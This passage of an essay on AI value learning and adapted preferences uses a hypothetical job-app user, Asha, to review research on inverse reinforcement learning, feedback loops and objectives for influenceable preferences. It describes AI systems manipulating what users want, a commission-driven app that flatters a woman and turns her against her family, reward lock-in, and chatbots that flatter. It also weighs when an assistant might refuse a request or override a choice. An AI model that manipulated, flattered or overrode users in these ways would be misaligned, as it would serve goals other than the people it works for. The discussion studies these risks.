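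Economists usually remove the ambiguity by fixing the value of one action in advance, for instance by setting the value of not applying for anything to zero in every situation. Rawat and Rust warn that if this guess is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong even though the model fits the behavior perfectly. For someone poor the guess could easily be wrong, since doing nothing is much worse in a month when the rent is due. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes a similar point about the formula assumed to describe how people choose. If people don't choose that way, the method still produces a definite reward function, but it may not be theirs. Predicting someone's behavior accurately is therefore weak evidence that a model has captured what they value.

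### Changing the options and watching

Rawat and Rust describe work proving that a learner can recover a person's rewards up to a constant if it watches her in two environments that work differently enough. This suggests that any change in Asha's circumstances, such as a new midday bus, could help an assistant infer what she wants. If she starts applying across the city the following week, she probably wanted to all along, as many of the women in the field experiments seem to have.

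The proof assumes she has the same rewards in both environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about her own objective. The learned reward then carries over to new settings about as well as the demonstrator's own behavior does. But a single reward still has to explain what she does in every environment. If wants adapt, new options may change what Asha wants as well as what she can get. When she takes an office job a year after the bus arrives, the learner can't determine whether she wanted it before or came to want it once it was possible.

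Bhattacharya and Martin point out that if a large enough subsidy would persuade everyone who considers an option to take it, then anyone who still doesn't take it hasn't considered it. On that assumption, if the town job paid a fortune and 70 women in 100 took it, the other 30 hadn't considered it. This would help the assistant tell whether women in Asha's neighborhood overlook office work or dislike it. It wouldn't show whether the dislike is a matter of taste or adaptation, since women of both kinds would take the job for a fortune.

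To tell a faded wish from a lifelong taste for local work, the assistant needs a situation in which they lead to different behavior. A long trial is the most likely candidate, because a faded wish might come back with experience, whereas a lifelong taste probably wouldn't change much. Suppose that after six months in an office, 40 percent of women whose wish had faded would choose to stay, compared with 10 percent of women who had always preferred local work. The earlier probabilities were 20 percent for adaptation and 80 percent for taste. If Asha stays, the probability of adaptation rises to 50 percent. If she goes back to her old jobs, it falls only to about 14 percent, because most women with faded wishes would go back too.

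These figures are invented, and the calculation is no more reliable than the theory behind them. Women who had always liked local work might also get used to an office in six months. If they did so as often as the others regained their old wish, the trial could not distinguish the two groups.

A record that began earlier would be more useful. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that most methods that allow for human error still assume that a person's way of behaving stays fixed. The paper drops this assumption to study people who are still learning. An assistant that had known Asha at twenty would have seen her apply for office work and then stop. That sequence is likely if her wish faded and unlikely if she always preferred local work, so it would favor the first explanation.

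A woman's record of job applications wouldn't show whether she had lost interest in office work or only lost hope of getting it, unless she later learned that her chances had improved. Even then, a woman who gave up office work because she discovered she liked her neighborhood could have left the same record, and nobody would call her preference adaptive.

### Comparing Asha with people like her

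An assistant could also look at women who resemble Asha but have better options. Suppose that in a district near the offices, 80 percent of women choose office work when they can get it, compared with only 20 percent in Asha's district. The difference might suggest that life in Asha's district has worn away an ambition that most women would otherwise have.

Wang (2026) shows in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* that this inference, which compares people who face different options, is valid only if the options were assigned at random. In Wang's example, half the users of a food-delivery platform love sushi and half love pizza. The platform adds an expensive sushi restaurant that nobody orders from, and shows it mainly to people who have ordered sushi before. Among users who see only the two original restaurants, 10 percent order from the cheaper sushi place. Among users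 who also see the expensive one, 90 percent do. The expensive restaurant has no effect on anyone's choice, but an analyst comparing the two groups might conclude that it makes the cheaper one look attractive.

Wang proves that any pattern of choices could come from consistent people with varied tastes, if their options can depend on those tastes. In Asha's city, for example, women who like office work may have moved closer to the offices, while women who like to be near their families may have stayed where they were.

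Wang doesn't discuss adaptation, but the proof applies to it. The proof requires only that tastes and options be correlated in the data, and they will be whether people's tastes led them to their options or their options shaped their tastes. A comparison between districts can't show which came first. A job app that chooses what to show people based on their past clicks makes this worse, because it creates the same kind of link between tastes and options that misled the analyst.

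Wang shows that such data can still narrow down what users would choose. In the restaurant example, the choices and how often each list appeared imply that exactly half of all users would pick the cheaper sushi place from the original pair, and that between 45 and 50 percent would pick it if everyone saw all three restaurants. Data from several cities with different tastes can give exact answers if the platform uses the same rule everywhere and bases it on what it expects each person to choose.

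Random assignment is simpler where it is possible. Because a lottery decided which village councils were reserved for women leaders, economists could attribute the change in girls' ambitions to the leaders. An app's developers could likewise show more office jobs to a random selection of users for a year and measure whether their interest grew. This would give an average for women like Asha, who might not be typical. The average would still be useful, because the learner's starting guess about adaptation needs some basis, and her own choices will never correct that guess.

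### Asking her

People can tell an assistant things about their past that their clicks can't reveal. The assistant could ask Asha what she hoped to do when she was twenty, rather than whether she is happy with her work. Suppose 60 percent of women whose wish had faded would mention an old ambition for office work, compared with 10 percent of the others. If Asha brings up bookkeeping, the probability that her preference is adapted rises from 20 to 60 percent, a larger change than years of her choices produced.

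Asha's answer would still be weak evidence about what caused her preferences. Many people have good reasons for dropping ambitions they had at twenty, and some whose wishes faded long ago have forgotten them or find them embarrassing. Asha might also keep quiet if she suspects that her answer will affect which jobs she sees.

Conversation should be better at uncovering constraints, if the assistant can notice what people leave out. People seldom explain circumstances they take for granted. Asha might ask for jobs that finish by noon without mentioning that her mother needs care. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi et al., 2026) tests whether language models notice such unstated circumstances. It uses 400 short messages asking for help, each written around a situation documented by the United Nations or a human rights organization. The situations cover more than 80 regions. In one, a girl in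 Afghanistan, where the authorities bar girls over twelve from secondary school, watches her twin brother leave for school each morning.

The test draws on Sen's idea of conversion factors, the personal, social and environmental conditions that determine whether someone can use a right or a resource. Each message depends on at least one of these factors, which it hints at but never states. To check that the hints were fair, Iranmanesh and colleagues asked people who knew the regions to read a random sample of 200 messages and work out who was writing and what obstacle the writer faced. The readers recognized the situation in 94.5 percent of the messages.

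An automated judge then scored the replies of 15 models from 1 to 5. All 15 scored lower for giving advice the person could act on than for understanding the person's situation, by 24 percent on average. The best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 4.41 for understanding and 4.17 for usable advice. No model averaged above 3.08 for safety, which measures whether following the advice could lead to injury, arrest, or punishment by family, employers or neighbors. Some replies were badly out of touch. When a child trapped in debt bondage at a Pakistani brick kiln asked for help, models suggested talking openly with his father and practicing mindfulness.

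More capable models didn't reliably give safer advice. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 for usable advice but 0.09 lower for safety. The stronger models also sounded more caring, so the gap between how kind a reply seemed and how safe it was grew with overall performance. A user would have trouble telling good advice from bad by its tone.

The scores for understanding are still encouraging for the narrower problem of choice sets. A learner that treats every listing as a job Asha could have taken cannot account for a missing bus. A language model that reads her messages might find evidence of one, and the learner could then give more weight to the possibility that only local jobs were open to her. In the worked example, that would keep the learner's estimate near 50 or 60 percent instead of 99.8 percent.

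This evidence has limits. All the messages were in English, a single automated judge produced the main scores, and Iranmanesh and colleagues deleted messages when local readers couldn't work out the situation behind them. The test therefore shows how well models use clues that are present, and real messages may contain fewer of them.

HearsayBench tests constraints, not adapted preferences. The people in its messages generally know that something is wrong and have asked for help with it. A woman who once wanted to be a bookkeeper but no longer does won't ask how to become one, so the assistant will probably have to raise the subject. A model that is good at spotting hidden obstacles might then mistake a woman who simply likes her work for one who has given up her ambition.

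## Whether learning from adapted preferences entrenches injustice

A wrong guess about what Asha wants does little harm until the assistant acts on it. The harm grows if acting on the guess produces new data that seem to confirm it. Suppose bookkeeping offices wronged Asha by ignoring applicants like her. A job app would entrench that wrong if it made the effects last longer or reach more people. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) warns more generally that an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helps to "induce, intensify, or narrow".

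### How the loop closes

The feedback loop has five steps:

1. Asha wants little from office work, because her old wish has faded.
2. The assistant learns from her choices that office jobs are worth little to her.
3. It shows her fewer of them.
4. She never finds out what such a job would be like, or that offices now hire people like her.
5. Her wants stay low, and her next choices confirm the assistant's estimate.

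The loop can narrow what she sees even if her preferences stay the same. Suppose her screen holds five local jobs and five town jobs, and she is four times as likely to click on a local one. Each month the app divides the screen in proportion to the previous month's clicks, so in the second month she sees eight local jobs and two town jobs. She now sees four times as many local jobs and is still four times as likely to click on each one, so her clicks favor local jobs 16 to 1. A month later the ratio is 64 to 1, and in the month after that a town job appears only about once in every six or seven screens, though her preference for local jobs is still only four to one.

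A developer can prevent this by dividing the clicks on each kind of job by the number of times it appeared, which keeps the estimate at four to one. The other steps can fail too:

| Step | What would break it |
|---|---|
| Low wants lead to a low estimate | The assistant allows for jobs she couldn't take, or asks about her past |
| A low estimate leads to fewer offers | The app reserves a few places for jobs unlike her past choices |
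| Fewer offers lead to no experience | She hears about office work from a friend or another app |
| No experience keeps her wants low | Her wish revives anyway, or experience would never have revived it |
| Low wants confirm the estimate | The app stops treating jobs it never showed her as jobs she turned down |

The app's influence depends on how much of what Asha knows about work comes through it. Fazelpour and Magnani (2025), in *Aspirational Affordances of AI*, argue that people imagining their future consider only a few possibilities, and that the ones they often encounter are easier to recall and so seem more likely. They think AI needs more scrutiny than films or advertisements because its suggestions are personal, persuasive and usually made in private, where nobody else can object, and because a few companies control most of the systems. But they deny that exposure has a fixed effect.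 An advertisement for a college may not move someone who has no money or family support, and seeing an office job in the app might not move Asha either.

The village councils in West Bengal are better evidence that exposure can lead people to want more, since girls there became more ambitious after years under women leaders. Those girls were still forming their ambitions, so the loop may harm someone their age more than it harms Asha, who has already given hers up.

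The same loop would run if Asha had always liked local work, but it would do her very little harm. It becomes a matter of justice when unfair treatment led her to want less, or when the app uses her choices to narrow what other people see.

### When a system can change what people want

Most value learners treat a person's wants as fixed, so they can't represent this loop. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that can. In the standard model, an AI system's actions change the state of the world, and one reward function scores the results. The new model adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects her evaluations. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world.

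The system then needs a rule for which wants to serve. Two of the possible totals are

initial reward: Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

real-time reward: Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where s is the state of the world, a is the system's action, and the sum runs over all periods t. The first scores every period by the wants the person had at the start, and the second scores each period by the wants she has at the time.

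Carroll and colleagues argue that developers already make this choice, usually without noticing. A recommender system that maximizes clicks as they come in roughly maximizes real-time reward. A developer who learns a person's reward function once and then trains a system to maximize it uses initial reward.

Optimizing for a person's initial preferences can cause "reward lock-in," where the system keeps those preferences from changing. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns Charlie's preferences at a time when he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot will go on encouraging those patterns, even if he would soon have begun to question them. If he did change his mind, the chatbot might best satisfy his initial preferences by changing it back.

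Retraining the system regularly may not help, because someone whose preferences are locked in may express them again. If the developer retrained Asha's assistant every January, she would still be choosing local jobs, partly because the assistant had shown her little else.

Serving someone's initial wants also does not guarantee that those wants will stay the same. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, and his assistant encourages him. Once he becomes a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self wanted it.

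### Asha over five periods

Suppose the assistant recommends either a local job or a town job in each of five periods. A local job is always worth 1 to Asha. A town job is worth 0 until she has seen two, and 3 after that.

| Plan | Scored by her initial wants | Scored by her wants as they change |
|---|---|---|
| Local jobs every time | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 |
| Town jobs every time | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 |

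An assistant that serves Asha's initial wants always recommends local jobs, which beat town jobs by 5 to 0. One that serves her wants as they change recommends town jobs, which win by 9 to 5. This second assistant must look at least four periods ahead, because local jobs win by 2 to 0 over two periods and the plans tie over three. If the company judged its assistant by each period's clicks alone, Asha would never see a town job.

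Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for simple cases in which a person's wants can change once and never change back. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could before, changing her wants becomes the best plan once the system looks far enough ahead. But planning over a shorter period doesn't remove every bad incentive. Clickbait gets attention immediately and loses trust later, so a system that ignores the future will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

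So far the assistant has known that Asha will come to want town jobs. Suppose instead that it gives this a probability of p and plans to return to local jobs after two periods if her wants haven't changed. Trying town jobs then scores 9 if her wants change and 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 if they don't, for an average of 3 + 6p. This is higher than the 5 from local jobs only if p is above one third. In the invented figures for a six-month office trial, about 16 percent of women in Asha's position would want to stay, which is too few to justify trying town jobs over five periods but enough over nine.

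The assistant also needs data to estimate p. If it has never recommended town jobs to women in Asha's district, it has no record of what happens when it does. The loop can therefore prevent the assistant from collecting evidence that breaking the loop would be worthwhile.

In a real app the choice would be less stark. If the screen had ten places, giving one to a town job would lower Asha's score by only a tenth of a point per period, judged by her initial wants, so the assistant could be much less confident that she would come to like it and still show it.

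### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI system could pursue when people's wants change. The table applies each one to Asha, assuming that without the assistant she would keep taking local jobs.

| Objective | How it scores a plan | What it recommends to Asha |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By her wants in each period | Town jobs (9 against 5) |
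| Final reward | By her wants at the end | Town jobs (15 against 5) |
| Initial reward | By her wants at the start | Local jobs (5 against 0) |
| Natural shifts reward | By the wants she would have had without the assistant | Local jobs (5 against 0) |
| Constrained real-time reward | By her wants in each period, but the assistant may not affect how they develop | Local jobs |
| Myopic reward | By her present wants, ignoring later periods | Local jobs (1 against 0) |
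| Privileged reward | By the wants that the designer considers correct | Whatever the designer's choice implies |
| ParetoUD | It accepts a plan only if all the wants she could come to have rate it at least as highly as inaction, then picks an efficient one | Local jobs |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either encourage undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. In Asha's case, only real-time reward and final reward lead to town jobs without a ruling from the designer, and these two also reward manipulation most readily. Final reward is especially permissive because it gives the system full credit for anything it gets people to approve of in the end. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual way of training chatbots resembles this objective, which may help explain why chatbots flatter people.

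The last objective in the table is the most protective, but its result depends on what counts as inaction. If inaction means that Asha carries on with local jobs, the objective rules out even a single town job, because that would lower the plan's score, measured by her initial wants, from 5 to 4. If inaction means a blank screen, which scores 0, all the plans pass and the objective doesn't distinguish between local jobs and town jobs.

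Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. People help friends whose wants are changing without any theory of which wants should count, so an assistant might also do this acceptably.

### The same numbers for a manipulator

Now suppose the app's owner earns a commission on every worker the app sends to a warehouse across town. Night shifts there are worth nothing to Asha at first. The app tells her that her family is holding her back, and praises her each time she looks at a shift. After working two shifts, she depends on the praise, and a shift is worth 3 to her. Local jobs are still worth 1.

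The scores are the same as before. The manipulative plan loses by 5 to 0 if her initial wants count, and wins by 9 to 5 if her wants count as they change. An objective computed only from these scores must therefore rate showing her bookkeeping jobs the same as luring her into the warehouse.

Carroll and colleagues make the same point with two other characters. A recommender system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he doesn't want now but would endorse afterwards. A digital trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired, which she also doesn't want now but would endorse afterwards. Before the change, being left alone is worth 10 to each of them and the system's influence is worth −100. After it, being left alone is worth −100 and the influence is worth 100. From three periods on, real-time reward favors influencing both of them, since −100 + 100 + 100 is more than three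 times 10. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but no single objective based on the numbers can do both. (Even Diana's case is debatable, because she may have good reason to want some peace.)

A natural reply is that the model leaves out the facts that matter. The warehouse app flatters Asha and turns her against her family, while the other assistant only shows her some jobs. A designer could add these facts, and Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on what the model omits. They also suggest letting people say how they want their preferences to change. Asha could tell her assistant that she is happy to discover new kinds of work but doesn't want it to pressure her.

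That would help a great deal with the warehouse, but less if her idea of what she may hope for has also adapted, because she might then ask the assistant not to show her anything new. Somebody also has to decide which facts about an influence make it acceptable, and they can't determine that from the scores.

### Earlier evidence from careers and health care

If people with adapted wants prefer recommendations that fit those wants, a developer who maximizes satisfaction will tend to keep the loop going. A study of college students, *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations* (2021), gives some support to this worry. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a system to suggest college majors from people's Facebook likes, using data on 16,619 users. One version, which learned from women's choices when advising women and from men's when advising men, recommended computer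 science and mechanical engineering only to men.

For the other version, the researchers represented each user's tastes as a list of numbers, p, and removed the part of it that differed between the average woman and the average man:

p′ = p − (p · v)v

Here v is the unit vector from the average man to the average woman. This version recommended computer science to women and men about equally often.

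The researchers then gave three suggestions each to 202 students at an American university. A suggestion scored 1 if the student would consider it as a future career, 0.5 if the student didn't know, and 0 otherwise. Suggestions from the gender-aware version averaged 0.372 and those from the debiased version 0.279, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Students were least willing to consider majors they thought the other sex dominated, even though most said gender stereotypes in career choice were undesirable.

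The study has serious limits as evidence about adaptation. More than 80 percent of the students had already settled on a major. When Wang and colleagues debiased the system, they also removed its tendency to favor popular majors, so some students may have turned down suggestions because the majors were obscure. Both versions also predicted people's actual majors very poorly. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the debiased version scored 0.005 for its top three suggestions, and the gender-aware version scored 0.0009.

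Even if students did prefer the stereotyped suggestions, their desires may not have adapted. Wang and colleagues think unconscious bias played a part, but they point out that an unbiased student might also avoid a field where she expects discrimination. She may still want to be an engineer, but a developer who chose between the two versions by acceptance alone would pick the one that never recommends engineering to her.

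A better-known case from American health care involves constraint instead of adaptation. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that helped select patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, largely because they had less access to care. At the score that led to automatic enrollment, Black patients had about 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to be enrolled, the Black share of enrollees would have risen from about 18 to 47 percent.

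This can happen even if nobody wants less treatment. The software treated low spending as a sign of low need, much as Asha's assistant would treat a missing bus as a sign that she prefers to work nearby. In both cases, people with fewer opportunities get fewer offers. Working with the manufacturer, the researchers reduced the bias by 84 percent by changing the software to predict health as well as cost. They didn't need to work out what the patients wanted.

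### Recent evidence from language models

Language models can start the loop before a person has chosen anything. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent language models 86,000 requests for advice on negotiating a job offer. The candidates' qualifications and jobs stayed the same while the signs of their gender varied. In the larger of the two experiments, which used names and pronouns, all four models recommended higher salaries for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, at $1,594.

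The models also advised women and men to ask for different things, giving remote work, parental leave and flexible hours a higher priority for women, and company shares and help with relocation a higher priority for men. In their open-ended advice, 80 percent of the mentions of childcare support were addressed to women and 89 percent of the mentions of client engagement were addressed to men. Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults which of these terms they associated with caregivers and which with breadwinners, and the models' priorities matched the answers closely.

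None of the candidates had mentioned children or said what they wanted from work, so the models were making assumptions about individuals from their gender, not learning from anyone's adapted behavior in these conversations. A woman who followed the advice might then behave in a way that a value learner would record as her preference. This is a guess, since Born and colleagues measured the advice and not what people did with it. They also used only three professional occupations and names that Americans tend to associate with white people, so the gap may be larger or smaller for someone like Asha.

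Users can't always correct a model's low estimate of them by telling it more about themselves. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) found that language models steered men toward engineering, and women and transgender people toward social policy. Women and transgender users still got many social-policy suggestions even when the request emphasized a strong background in engineering.

Other results are less one-sided. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a language model wrote career essays about women and men. With instructions designed to produce bias, it gave women stereotypically female occupations 93.5 percent of the time and stereotypically male ones never. With neutral instructions, it gave both women and men stereotypically male occupations 67.5 percent of the time. A model that behaved the second way might at least mention engineering to a girl who had never considered it, but it would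 be a poor adviser to anyone who wanted to be a nurse.

Giving each group what it typically says it wants wouldn't solve the problem. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations, points out that a system could accurately represent every group's usual view of gender roles and still pass on the prejudice in those views. It also argues that raw preferences often reproduce failings that people say they want to escape. The students who disapproved of stereotypes but avoided majors dominated by the other sex are an example.

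### Keeping up with change and limiting it

A value learner can also help people want more. Asha's relatives told her that offices didn't hire people like her, but an app could show her an office that does, and women from her district who work there. It could do this for thousands of people at little cost, and learn from their reactions whom it helps. Developers who use this method can still offer people things they haven't chosen before.

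Developers can also update a system as people's values change. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) notes that if researchers had built a widely used AI in 1956 and aligned it with their own values, it would now be holding back moral progress. Retraining a large model every time values shift is expensive, so Freedman proposes a cheaper method. The developer first learns a small set of basic reward functions and models each person's preferences as a weighted mixture of them. A jury of these personal models then votes on the AI system's possible answers. As values change, the developer surveys new people, estimates only their weights, and adds them to the jury.

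Freedman tested this on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with values specified by hand. After 20 comparisons per person, the estimated models ranked pairs of answers correctly 86 to 91 percent of the time. Juries from different centuries chose different answers to questions about gender equality and marriage.

If values shift by at most δ between surveys and the jury includes people from the last ω surveys, out-of-date jurors add at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the jury's error. With monthly surveys and jurors from the last five months, the limit is 2δ, the most that values could shift in two months. A shorter window reduces this lag but leaves fewer jurors, who may represent the population less well.

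This works well against a system that stays the same while people's values change, but less well against the feedback loop, because the method follows changes in values only after they happen. If the app has kept women in Asha's district from ever considering office work, they will still say in a new survey that they don't want it, and the updated jury will represent them accurately.

*Constructive Alignment*, which describes people as partly forming their preferences through AI systems, proposes controlling the system's influence directly. *Constructive Alignment* sets out five constraints:

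- The system shouldn't increase conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- She should still endorse what happened when she looks back on it.
- The system may change her preferences only by a limited amount and at a limited speed.
- It shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The fourth constraint would rule out an app that lied to Asha about the warehouse. The fifth gives the assistant a reason to keep some town jobs on her screen. The second is weaker than it seems, because Asha will look back at the end and approve whichever jobs she is shown. She will keep her initial wants if she sees only local jobs and form new ones if she sees town jobs, and she will judge by the wants she has at the end.

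The third constraint compares the person's preferences with what they would have been under some baseline, such as no intervention. If Δₜ is the difference at time t, the system must satisfy

Δₜ ≤ δ_max for every t, and Σ Δₜ ≤ B

where B is the total influence budget. In the five-period example, recommending town jobs raises their value to Asha from 0 to 3, so her preferences differ from the baseline by 3 in each of the last three periods, for a total of 9. A budget below 9 rules out this plan. It also rules out the warehouse app's plan, and for the same reason.

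*Constructive Alignment* concedes that a baseline of no intervention is not enough when people's preferences reflect structural harm such as discrimination, and that protecting their agency may then require intervening. Asha's baseline includes the effects of the offices' rejections, so a tight budget would preserve those effects while protecting her. The developer could choose a different baseline, such as the wants she might have had if the offices had answered her letters, but her record doesn't contain those wants.

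## Choosing a standard for correction and deciding who sets it

A developer who limits an assistant's influence on Asha has to decide which of her possible wants to measure that influence against, and can't settle this from her record. Anyone who corrects for adaptation faces a similar decision. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed at least five standards: a minimum level of each central capability, what people would want if they were informed, the history of how a preference formed, a measure of empowerment, and norms that people negotiate for an AI system's role.

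### Norms for an assistant's role

Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues make the case for negotiated norms in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They object to four assumptions that they find throughout the field:

1. People act, more or less, so as to satisfy their preferences.
2. A rational agent maximizes expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.
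3. An AI system that serves one person should satisfy her preferences.
4. An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

In their view, people construct preferences from values, norms and reasons. A preference is therefore good evidence of what someone values but a poor target for an AI system.

Adaptation is one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' examples. They accept that an assistant could serve informed preferences when someone's wants change because she has learned something. But when her wants adapt to an oppressive environment, they see no sense in which the new wants are better informed or more rational than the old ones. Combining a person's past, present and future wants wouldn't help unless somebody decided how much weight to give each.

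They suggest asking instead what a good assistant would do. Developers already train chatbots partly in this way. People who compare two answers for a developer usually judge which is more helpful or truthful, not which they would enjoy more, much as a judge at a flower show can rank the roses without wanting any of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant like this:

- It doesn't assume that it knows what a person wants, or that what she wants in one context holds in another. Asha's choice of jobs would tell it little about what she wants for her daughter.
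- It recognizes that some options are hard to compare. It helps her make an informed choice and stays neutral about which option is best.
- It respects the values behind her requests, and lets those values grow and change without manipulating or restricting them.
- It respects other people, and may refuse to help her harm them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by each kind of system to negotiate its norms. For example, self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road, while a chatbot should avoid harmful language. Some people may deserve a larger say. Copyright holders might get a veto over copying, and developers might ask the people most exposed to a harm to judge it, since they often know most about it. An agreement might count as fair if it leaves everyone better off than they were at a fair starting point or, more strictly, if nobody could reasonably reject the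 norms.

If people fail to agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say a developer could use norms people would hypothetically accept, or let groups run separate systems where outsiders have little at stake. They also think people will agree more easily on rules than on a ranking of every possible outcome, which seems right.

The proposal is vaguest about adaptation. A good assistant lets values change in acceptable ways, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to tell these from unacceptable ones. Negotiation can also reproduce adapted preferences. Suppose the owner of Jayamma's kiln had asked the workers to agree on norms for a system that assigned jobs. Jayamma accepted that only men could expect promotion, so she might have agreed to a system that considered only men for it. The stricter idea of fairness would help, because she could reasonably reject that norm even if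 she didn't, but somebody else would then have to judge what was reasonable.

### Five standards applied to four people

The standards are easier to compare when applied to particular people. The first is a badly malnourished villager who has never known anything else and doesn't complain. The second has used a wheelchair since birth and is content with life. The third gave up a career to keep house in a traditional family and could still go back to work. The fourth is Asha, who we will assume knows that offices would hire her but has lost interest.

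| Standard | Malnourished villager | Contented disabled person | Woman who returned home | Asha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability floor | She is owed food and health care | Contentment doesn't cancel a claim to ramps, transport or work | No correction, since she can still leave | She is owed a fair chance at office work, whether or not she takes it |
| Informed preference | She would want more food if she knew her condition | The preference stands, unless "informed" means having walked | The preference stands, since she has tried both lives | The preference stands, since she knows the facts |
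| Formation history | Nothing to correct, since no earlier wish faded | Nothing to correct, since no earlier wish faded | The preference stands, since her career was still open when she changed her mind | Suspect, since her wish faded after rejections |
| Empowerment measure | Food and health add options | Ramps add options, but so might an operation the person doesn't want | A system might discourage steps that are hard to reverse | An office job adds options, even if she ignores it |
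| Negotiated role norms | A health assistant should tell her; a shopping app might not have to | Help with what the person asks for, especially if disabled people helped write the norms | Respect her decision | Show her some unfamiliar jobs and don't press her |

Most of the standards support helping the villager, though for different reasons, so a developer can act in her case without first deciding which standard is correct. The exception is formation history, which is a poor guide to people who never had the wish in the first place. Most of the standards also give no reason to correct the preference of the woman who returned home. But an assistant that only counted options might be reluctant to help her give up her flat in the city, however carefully she had thought about it.

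The standards' results differ most for Asha, so the choice of standard largely decides the outcome for someone like her. She passes the informed-preference test but fails the history test, and whether she meets the capability floor depends on how employers treat her and hardly at all on what she wants.

### Who makes the value judgments

Each standard needs a value judgment somewhere, and the person who makes it is often not the person it affects.

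A capability floor requires somebody to choose the capabilities and decide how much of each is enough. Nussbaum leaves the details to each society, so a legislature or a court would normally settle them. Where no law covers the matter, the app's developer would have to decide.

Informed preference is less neutral than it looks, because someone has to decide what counts as "full information". In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that preferences alone cannot settle this question. Whoever writes the learner's model of human error settles it for everyone. A designer might say that the wheelchair user who has never walked lacks relevant information, but the wheelchair user could say the same of a designer who has never used a wheelchair. Edelman and colleagues add that even choosing which questions to ask requires some theory of what people value, because there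 are infinitely many comparisons a system could ask someone to make.

If a preference's history is the standard, a philosopher or designer has to decide which influences spoil a preference. Asha's relatives discouraged her from applying to offices, while other people's relatives encourage them to become doctors. Both are family pressure, but most people would worry only about Asha's case. As with Nussbaum's serf and basketball player, the histories alone don't explain why.

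With an empowerment measure, an engineer decides how finely to divide the outcomes and how strongly to favor people who have few options. These judgments are the easiest to miss, and few users would think to object to them, because they look like technical settings.

When norms are negotiated, the important judgments may come before the negotiation. The owner of Asha's app could describe it as a search tool, which only has to return what she looks for, or as a careers adviser, which should probably mention bookkeeping. That choice would largely determine the app's duties. The owner would also choose whom to invite, which could affect the norms they agree on. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a study in which members of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed norms for AI, and their rules differed from the developers'.

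Edelman and colleagues hope to do better with "thick models of value", which would record people's reasons for their preferences as well as the preferences themselves, and so might distinguish ambition from outside pressure. They admit that such models are still mostly theoretical. Asha's reasons could also have adapted along with her wants.

### How sure an assistant should be before it acts

Choosing a standard doesn't determine what an assistant may do when someone falls short of it. Nussbaum could conclude that society owes Asha a fair chance at office work and still think that nobody should push her into it. An assistant that suspects a harmful adaptation could respond in ways that intrude on Asha to very different degrees. It could inform her, offer her an option, ask her a question, refuse to help with what she wants, or override her choice.

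A simple calculation shows why the difference matters. Let p be the probability that Asha's preference is a harmful adaptation. Let B be the benefit of acting if the suspicion is right, and C the cost of acting if it is wrong. Compared with doing nothing, acting is worthwhile on average when

pB > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, so the assistant should act only if

p > C/(B + C)

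Suppose B is 9 on whatever scale measures how well Asha's life goes. If she would lose 1 from an offer when the suspicion is wrong, the offer is worth making only if the probability that the suspicion is right is above 1/10, or 10 percent. For an override that would lose her 27, the probability must be above 27/36, or 75 percent. At 10 percent, nine people in ten would lose 1 each from an unnecessary offer and the tenth would gain 9. The table adds invented losses for the other actions.

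| Action | What the assistant does for Asha | C | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | Tells her what bookkeepers earn | 0.5 | About 5% |
| Offering | Puts a bookkeeping job on her screen | 1 | 10% |
| Asking | Asks what she hoped to do at twenty | 3 | 25% |
| Refusing to help | Won't send her application for another badly paid job | 9 | 50% |
| Overriding | Hides the local jobs | 27 | 75% |

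The benefit varies between actions. If Asha's wish has faded, she may ignore the bookkeeping job. If an offer would help only one in three of the people who need it, its average benefit falls from 9 to 3 and the threshold rises from 10 to 25 percent. Costs change too, since a question that is welcome once may insult someone when the assistant repeats it.

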